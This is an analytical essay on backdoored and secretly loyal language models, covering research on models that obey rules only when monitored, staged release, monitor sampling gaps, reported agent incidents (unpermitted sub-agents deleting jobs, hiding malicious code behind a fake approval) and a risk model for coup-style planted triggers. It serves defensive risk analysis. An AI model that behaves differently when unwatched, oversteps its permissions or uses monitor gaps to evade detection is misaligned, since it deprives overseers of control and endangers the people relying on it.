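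The habit also spread to answers outside that personality, probably because OpenAI reused some of the model's own outputs as training examples. In March 2026 the company retired the personality. It also removed the reward from training and filtered creature words out of the data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it had the habit too. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding agent's prompt to suppress the habit.

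The company had no wrongdoer to punish in this case, and going back to an older checkpoint would have helped little while the reward stayed in place. It had to understand the training and change it. That took several months for a quirk that users could see and joke about, and it would probably take longer for a trigger that few people ever set off.

A more worrying behaviour also appeared in run after run. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for doing its tasks well and following business rules that made it less helpful, such as always recommending the more expensive plan. A file in the model's environment showed whether anyone was monitoring the session. The team gave rewards only in monitored sessions, so a model that always followed the rules scored the same as one that followed them only when watched.

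Before this training, the model followed the rules 1 to 18 percentage points more often when monitored, depending on the task. Afterwards the gap averaged between 43 and 95 points, based on four runs for each of the three tasks. Restoring the checkpoint from before this training and repeating the training would most likely widen the gap again. A better remedy might be to reward the model in sessions it believes are unmonitored, but that requires deceiving it successfully.

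The experiment doesn't show that reward training creates such triggers on its own, because the team had first taught the model certain values, such as helping as many people as possible over time and treating rules as a means to an end. A model without those values developed no such gap in two of the three tasks. The effect also appeared fully in one other model and partly in a second, but not in Nvidia's Nemotron models.

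Retraining on the same data can also replace one emergent trigger with another, as happened in the Hitler experiment. But when Dubiński and colleagues repeated their training on insecure code, the request for a Python string again caused misbehaviour. A company that retrains this way can't assume that the old trigger is gone or that it is the only one to test for.

### Limiting the damage in use

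No remedy so far is certain to work, so companies also need ways to run a model that may still have a trigger. One is staged release, in which a new model first goes to a small share of users. Suppose a company starts with 100 copies, each handling 1,000 requests a day, and an accidental cue appears in one request in 10,000. The copies will receive the cue about 300 times in a month. If the model misbehaves in 4.3% of those cases, as the fish-recipe model did when asked about the maritime industry, the company will have about 13 incidents to notice before it switches the other 9,900 copies to the new model.

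The same month of staged release would not reveal a trigger set for a date next year, or a password that the attacker is saving. Staged release is therefore one of the few remedies that work better on emergent triggers. It can still limit the harm from a planted one if the company permanently keeps part of the fleet on an older version. If half the copies lack the trigger, about 3,500 would defect on a day when 7,000 otherwise would have. This fails if the attacker planted the trigger at a stage of training that both versions share.

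Companies can also try to keep the cue from reaching the model. A separate program could reword each input, which might break up a password but would leave a topic or a public event intact. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) proposes hiding from the model whether it is being tested or in real use. If this works, it disables any trigger that depends on that difference, whether planted or emergent. The effect varied between models, and in some the information seemed to return in another form. The method also does nothing about other triggers, such as a politician's name.

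Narrow permissions don't depend on the cue. After the Lazarus experiments, Microsoft advised companies to give agents only the access they need, run the code they write in an isolated environment, restrict their network connections and have a person approve risky actions, according to Help Net Security. An agent that can't reach the internet can't download an attacker's program, whether its trigger was planted or accidental. But the more a company restricts its agents, the less work they can do, and people who approve hundreds of actions a day may stop reading them carefully.

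Banerjee and Aarne also suggest buying models from several developers and having the models check one another's work. This works best against planted triggers, because one attacker is unlikely to reach every developer. It may also help with emergent triggers, because the gap Mitrani Hadida and colleagues found did not appear in every model family. A monitor should come from a different developer than the model it monitors, though an attacker may have poisoned the monitor too.

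### The cost of switching a model off

Withdrawal is the surest way to stop a fleet, but by the time a company finds a trigger, hospitals, banks and government offices may rely on the model. Let W be the cost of a day without it, H the harm from a mass defection, and q the chance that one happens on a given day. Leaving the model running for another day is worse than switching it off when

qH > W.

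If q is 0.001, switching the model off is justified only if a mass defection would be more than 1,000 times as harmful as a day's outage. A defection by chatbots that give recipes might not be that harmful, but one by agents with control over a bank's software easily could be.

Discovering a trigger can change q, and the effect depends on the trigger's source. Someone who holds the password to a planted backdoor may use it as soon as they hear that the company has found the backdoor. The company may have to withdraw every copy at once and without warning, which is the most disruptive way to withdraw a model. Nobody is waiting to use an emergent trigger, so the company can usually replace the model over several weeks, provided that it keeps the cue secret in the meantime.

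A company can lower W in advance by keeping an older model, or a competitor's, ready to take over. That costs money every month, though the backup may never be needed, and customers may have built tools that work with only one model.

Switching off a model doesn't undo what it has already done. In the scenario that opens Banerjee and Aarne's report, nine months pass before anyone discovers that a coding agent has been adding bugs. By then nobody can tell good code from bad, and the government and companies have to rewrite years' worth of infrastructure from scratch. Records of which model wrote which code would reduce the amount they had to rewrite, whether the trigger was planted or emergent.

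A developer may be unable to withdraw a model whose weights are openly available. Microsoft and NVIDIA point out that the original developer cannot control every copy of a model that anyone can download and modify. The developer can publish a warning and a replacement, but some users won't see the warning, and others will have built new models on the old one.

### Is one catch enough?

Banerjee argues that defenders need to catch a secret loyalty only once per principal. After tracing it to the attacker, they can dismiss or prosecute that person, keep them out of other AI companies, and then retrain the model with much more confidence that the loyalty won't return. Catching one accidentally misaligned model gives no such assurance, because the next training run may produce another.

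The argument works well for a researcher who acted alone. If defenders catch 90% of attempts and an attacker gets only one, the chance of success is 10%. Suppose instead that the attacker can try again after each failure. The chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is then

1 − 0.9^n,

which is 41% for five attempts and 65% for ten. The value of a catch therefore depends on whether it really prevents the next attempt.

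A state can often try again. If a company dismisses an insider whom a foreign intelligence service recruited, the service can recruit someone else. Banerjee accepts that the argument is weaker for states, because they are skilled at hacking, hard to shut out of a network and difficult to prosecute, but thinks that attribution still has consequences for them. Against a state, it would be more accurate to say that defenders have to catch a loyalty once for each route, and that this is enough only if they then close the route.

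If a top executive planted the trigger, the person the company needs to remove may be in charge of the investigation. A board, a court or a government could step in, but someone would have to bring them evidence that the executive had not been able to suppress. Records held outside the company would help. In Forethought's coup scenario, the loyal models also do most of the company's research, so removing the executive would not be enough. The company could not trust those models to do the retraining and would have to replace them first.

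Defenders may also find a backdoor without learning who planted it. In July 2025 Microsoft discovered SesameOp, ordinary malware that received commands through one of OpenAI's services, in a network that intruders had been inside for months. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Detects "SesameOp" Backdoor Using OpenAI's API as a Stealth Command Channel* (2025) reported that OpenAI disabled the account the intruders were believed to have used, but that nobody knew who they were. They could open another account. A poisoner who publishes web pages under a false name would be at least as hard to identify.

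Unlike ordinary malware, a secret loyalty gives a clue to who planted it, because it favours somebody. But that person may not be responsible. An admirer could have planted it without being asked, or a rival could have planted a crude loyalty to a colleague, hoping that auditors would find it and the company would dismiss the colleague. If investigators wrongly blame the person the loyalty favours, the real planter keeps their access.

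The model's behaviour may not even show clearly whom it is loyal to. When Lamerton and Roger trained a model on examples of the loyal behaviour but not on examples of refusing to help other politicians, it also favoured some politicians similar to the intended one. Auditors who tested one of those politicians first might suspect the wrong principal. If the loyalty arose by accident, as Grok's habit of consulting Elon Musk's posts may have, there is no culprit to remove, and the company has to fix its training as it would for any other emergent trigger.

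## Could a planted trigger cause a catastrophe without a model that has lasting goals?

In principle it could, because the person who plants the trigger can supply the goal and do the long-term planning. Most accounts of AI catastrophe involve a model that has the same goal in every conversation and works towards it for months. With a planted trigger, the copies of the model only have to respond to a cue. A catastrophe here means severe harm that would continue after the company switched off the model, such as a successful coup.

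The argument has six premises:

1. Somebody wants to use a planted trigger in a way that could cause a catastrophe.
2. That person can plant it without anyone noticing.
3. The trigger survives the training that follows.
4. The cue reaches enough copies.
5. What the copies do adds up to lasting harm.
6. Defenders fail to stop them in time.

The evidence is strongest for the cue reaching many copies and weakest for their actions adding up to lasting harm.

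### Motive and opportunity

States that want to weaken a rival and company leaders who want power are the most plausible culprits. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), however, argues that few people would deliberately engineer a model to cause a catastrophe, because people act mostly out of self-interest.

This is a good reason to doubt that an employee would plant a trigger to wreck the country they live in. It is a much weaker reason to rule out a coup, since a plotter who ends up running the country has gained from it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raises a different problem in *Anthropic Risk Report*, which is that someone can introduce a flaw for one purpose and cause something much worse. For example, a spy who only wanted to read a rival's code might leave behind a backdoor that a more reckless person later finds.

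Anthropic also argues that it is difficult to insert a capable backdoor that escapes detection, but its recent incidents suggest that its monitoring has gaps. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, describes an employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that ran without permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of the problem from the deletion, and an agent that had quietly altered some training data would not have left such an obvious sign.

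In another incident, which lasted eleven months, a setting left about 50,000 people who gave feedback on Anthropic's models without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. The setting also stopped the company from recording what the filters would have flagged. Neither incident involved sabotage, and planting a backdoor is harder than making a mistake that goes unnoticed, because the backdoor also has to work.

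According to the same commentary, Anthropic's protection of its model weights isn't meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or states with previously unknown ways of breaking in. Anthropic says no leading developer meets that standard. This protection is mainly against theft, so it reveals little about how well the company guards its training data. But such insiders and states are among those best placed to plant a trigger.

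### From the training run to the fleet

Backdoors can survive further training, as they did in *Sleeper Agents*, but not reliably. Someone who poisons web pages has to hope that the backdoor lasts through months of training that they can't observe. An insider who plants one in the last stage of training avoids most of this risk.

A trigger meant for an opportunity five years away also has to be passed on from each model to its successor. An attacker might do this by poisoning each model's training data, or by making each model tamper with the next.

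There is direct evidence that a cue can reach every deployed copy of a model. Many models already receive the date in their system prompts, and one edit to Grok's prompt changed its answers to users everywhere. However, the few copies with access to important systems may not respond, for example because they run an older version without the trigger.

### From many acts to lasting harm

Current models can attempt serious attacks while pursuing a goal that lasts only for one task. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models, with normal safeguards removed and internet access allowed. The security blog reports that agents acted against real targets in ten of the runs, and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious case, an agent picked the wrong open-source project, offered it a real bug fix with malicious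 code hidden inside, and then used a second account to make the change look approved. Nobody had planted a trigger, and the agent had started out trying to complete the challenge.

Many such attacks at once would do serious damage, but they would not necessarily cause a catastrophe. Companies can restore deleted files from backups, replace leaked passwords and undo changes to code. Harm lasts longer when they have no sound version to restore, for example because nobody can tell which code was sabotaged or because the copies have corrupted the models that will replace them. It can also last if people exploit the disruption before anyone repairs it.

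Whether defenders can stop the copies in time depends on how visible the payload is. Anthropic's automated monitors sample only 0.2% of some internal traffic, and according to the security blog, the incidents behind the higher risk rating all happened in that traffic. If 7,000 copies each committed one harmful act there on the same day, and each act had a 0.2% chance of being sampled, the monitors would sample about 14 of the acts, and the chance of sampling none would be less than one in a million.

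The monitors would therefore almost certainly capture a mass defection, but they work after the event, and researchers read only about 50 transcripts a week. Mowshowitz adds that the false-alarm filter also removed most of the real cases in two tests. People would notice a fleet deleting files even without monitors, but they might miss one inserting subtle bugs. Anthropic has missed serious misbehaviour before. Mowshowitz says its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when trouble at OpenAI prompted a large review.

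### Why multiplying the six probabilities can mislead

A sceptic might give each premise a modest probability, multiply the six together and get a tiny number. This works only if each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true:

P(catastrophe) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × …

Using the average probability of each premise treats the premises as independent, which they aren't. For example, one insider with wide access could make four of them much more likely by planting the trigger unnoticed, doing so after most training has finished, putting the cue into the system prompt and switching off the monitoring.

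Here is an invented example. Suppose one would-be planter in ten is such an insider, for whom each of those four premises has an 80% chance of being true. For everyone else, each has a 10% chance. The average for each premise is then

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17.

Multiplying that average by itself four times gives about 0.0008, or one chance in 1,200. The correct figure is

0.1 × 0.8⁴ + 0.9 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.041,

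or about one in 24. The simple multiplication is too low by a factor of nearly 50, and almost all of the real risk comes from the insider.

Multiplying average probabilities can also overstate the risk, because a choice that makes one premise more likely may make another less likely. Suppose half of all planters choose a quiet payload, which has a 90% chance of staying hidden and a 1% chance of doing lasting harm. The other half choose an ambitious one, with a 10% chance of staying hidden and a 50% chance of doing lasting harm. The averages are 50% and 25.5%, and their product is about 13%. But the true chance that a payload both stays hidden and does lasting harm is only about 3%, because the payloads most likely to stay hidden are the least likely to do lasting harm.

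It therefore makes more sense to estimate the risk separately for each kind of planter and payload, then add the results. A company that did this would probably spend more on restricting a few powerful insiders than one that averaged the risk over all attackers.

### The planter as the source of consistency

The usual argument that catastrophe requires lasting goals is that a big plan has many steps, and a model that abandons the plan when a conversation ends won't finish it or hide what it did in earlier conversations.

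Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 relies on this kind of distinction. A model with coherent misaligned goals pursues them flexibly across very different situations and takes opportunities to avoid discovery, while a model with context-dependent misalignment does nothing to advance or hide a dangerous goal outside the situations that bring it out. Anthropic accepts that some forms of sabotage don't require coherent goals, but argues that a model without them is very unlikely to be systematically resisting efforts to study it.

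Whoever plants the trigger can make up for much of what a model without lasting goals lacks. They can remember the plan for years, choose when to activate the trigger, and give different tasks to copies in different jobs. The model doesn't have to lie to auditors who never show it the cue, because it has no hostile aim to conceal until it sees the cue.

Copies of a model with a planted trigger are similar to demolition charges. A charge has no goals, but a crew that puts enough charges in the right places and sets them off together can bring down a bridge. Unlike a demolition crew, which has surveyed the bridge, someone who plants a trigger during training may know very little about the systems in which the copies will be working a year later. They also can't correct 10,000 copies individually when something unexpected happens.

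People can make up for some of that too, if the copies only need to create an opening. In Forethought's example of officers who all rely on one AI adviser, every copy could respond to a given signal by falsely reporting that a coup had succeeded. This fixed payload needs no goal, and the deception has to last only until the plotters control the capital. The plotters handle everything that requires judgement, and their government could stay in power long after someone switches off the adviser.

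This seems to be the most plausible way for a planted trigger to cause a catastrophe without lasting goals in the model. But the plotters also need people, money and a plan outside the computer system, and ordinary investigators could find evidence of all three.

### What happens when the plan has to change

Designs that let the attack adapt put either a human or a goal back in charge.

| Design | Who adapts the plan after release? | Does the model have a lasting goal? | Main weakness |
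|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed payload | Nobody | No | Fails wherever the planter guessed wrong |
| Password that removes restrictions | The planter, by sending new orders | No | The planter needs a way to reach the copies |
| Password that releases a mission | Each activated copy | Only after the password | Copies may misunderstand the mission or get in each other's way |
| Standing loyalty | The model | Yes, all the time | The model has to hide its loyalty in every test |

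If a fixed payload doesn't work on the systems it encounters, running more copies doesn't help, because every copy fails for the same reason.

If a password removes the model's restrictions, the person who planted it can correct mistakes as they occur by giving new orders. The model still doesn't need a goal beyond obeying the latest order. One person can't write separate orders for 10,000 copies, but could ask one copy to write them for the others. That copy would then need to keep track of the plan for as long as the attack lasted, so it would be doing some of the planning itself.

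A password could also give a model a mission to pursue. Tests run before the password appears would find no lasting goal, because the model doesn't have one yet. Afterwards, each copy pursues the mission over many steps and may hide what it is doing. The goal might disappear when the conversation ends, but a copy could preserve it in notes or pass the password to others. The attack would therefore involve lasting goals, and evidence that a model lacks coherent goals in ordinary use does little to rule it out.

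A model with a standing loyalty has its goal from the start, so it would be as much a schemer as a model that had developed its own hostile aims. A catastrophe it caused would not count as one caused by a model without lasting goals.

### How capable the model has to be

According to Banerjee, a secretly loyal model can cause catastrophic harm only if it is really loyal to its principal, conceals that loyalty, and is capable enough to do the damage. These conditions best fit a standing loyalty. A fixed payload can work with less, because a simple rule replaces loyalty and the rarity of the cue keeps the behavior hidden. Its effect depends more on what the copies can access than on how capable they are.

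Davidson expects planted triggers to become catastrophic only around when AI matches human experts at AI research. Copies can tamper with later models much more easily once few people closely check the copies' work.

By the summer of 2026, models were getting closer to that point. CoBench, one of Anthropic's tests, measures how often a model can find the causes of technical problems that the company has already solved. Mowshowitz reports that Mythos 5 succeeded on 50.3% of them and an internal model called Model 2 on 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. Model 2 is about 22 points short of that, and it scored 12.5 points higher than Mythos 5.

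Anthropic also has an early-warning threshold, which a model crosses if automation doubles the pace of AI progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed this threshold by 15 July, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

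Davidson's condition is stricter than Anthropic's threshold, because AI could double the pace of research while people still made the important decisions. But his condition matters mainly for attacks that go through the next generation of models. An AI adviser doesn't need to be good at research to give every officer the same false report. The danger of that kind of attack depends on how heavily armies, banks and governments rely on one model, and they could come to rely on it heavily before AI reaches expert level at research.

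### Does the difficulty of alignment protect against planters?

Planting a loyalty is itself an alignment problem, since whoever plants it wants the model to hold a particular goal in situations nobody has tested. If a large company struggles to give its models the values it wants, someone working in secret should find it even harder.

Anthropic's attempts to create misaligned models for research partly support this. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* describes one model that behaved badly in some settings and well in others, as if it had a general tendency to misbehave but no particular aim. Models that researchers had trained to lie about certain subjects readily admitted it when pressed. Another team used heavy-handed training to give a model a hidden objective, then needed intensive further training to stop the model from revealing it.

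Anthropic concludes that small changes to its normal training are unlikely to produce a subtly or coherently misaligned model. Most of the experiments behind this conclusion used models older and weaker than Opus 4.6. Someone planting a trigger also isn't limited to small changes, particularly if they can fine-tune a copy in private and swap it for the approved model.

This difficulty offers little protection against fixed payloads, which require no goal. Souly and colleagues planted a simple response with 250 documents, and Zeng and colleagues needed to edit only a handful of neurons. Even a loyalty may be easier to instill than good character, because a developer needs a model to behave well almost everywhere, while a planter might be satisfied with one that serves the principal most of the time under narrow conditions. Lamerton and Roger's models served their principal about 70% of the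 time under such conditions.

The difficulty of alignment does not necessarily make AI safer overall, because it hinders developers as well as people trying to plant backdoors or secret loyalties. If it is very hard to give models chosen goals, both groups will fail more often, and more models will end up with harmful tendencies by accident. If it is easy, both will succeed more often. The difficulty may mostly determine whether planted or accidental harmful tendencies are the larger problem.

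### How Anthropic rates the risk

In its February *Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic left out threats in which deliberate harm by people plays a central role. It rated the remaining risk from Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". It acknowledged that data poisoning or other sabotage of training could change a model's alignment, and that it could not definitively rule this out. NDTV quotes a stronger warning, in which Anthropic says it expects backdoors from intentional data poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, repeated the rating but allowed that models that pursue dangerous goals only occasionally could cause harm.

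In August, Anthropic included planted behaviour in its analysis. It now separates engineered misalignment, which a person or an AI has caused on purpose, from misalignment that emerges naturally, and it counts data poisoning as engineered. Anthropic rates the engineered risk as low because a capable backdoor is hard to hide and few people would want to cause a catastrophe. This argument takes up less than a page of a 186-page document, and the rest of the analysis covers only natural misalignment.

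Mowshowitz also guesses that the risk is low, but he doubts both of Anthropic's reasons. He finds the boundary between the two categories hard to draw, because so much of the text on the internet is written to influence its readers, human or AI. Someone who floods the web with praise for a product is trying to change what models say about it, but presumably hasn't engineered misalignment in the sense Anthropic means.

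A low rating for planted behaviour also affects the overall risk rating. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its overall misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The company maintained that its arguments probably still supported "very low". Mowshowitz objects that the overall risk can't be lower than any one of its parts, and is inclined to call it "medium".

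This rating is in some tension with Anthropic's advice to others. Its scaling policy recommends that the whole industry protect against insiders, including the chief executive, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A company could consistently believe that such an attack is unlikely but harmful enough to justify expensive precautions. But Anthropic's belief that a backdoor would be hard to hide is less convincing while its weight security does not cover attacks by the strongest insiders.

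Outside review has not resolved the question. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their assessment for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questions the methods but affirms that the risk is low. Reviewers working only from a company's own account can find weak reasoning in it but can't find a backdoor that the company has missed.

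Anderson's criticism that AI companies underestimate widespread correlated failures is relevant to how Anthropic expects to catch misbehaviour. For much of the harm that could arise inside the company, Anthropic reasons that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, some of them where monitors could detect them, and that staff would notice at least one and respond. This is reasonable for a model that misbehaves occasionally, because the early attempts serve as a warning. But a rare cue that reaches every copy at once may produce no early attempts, in which case staff would get their first warning only when most of the harm was already occurring.

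Anthropic says one limitation of its analysis is that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. But it makes the argument about repeated attempts only for natural misalignment. The argument would be weakest for planted triggers, because whoever plants one can choose a cue that keeps every copy from misbehaving until the day of the attack.
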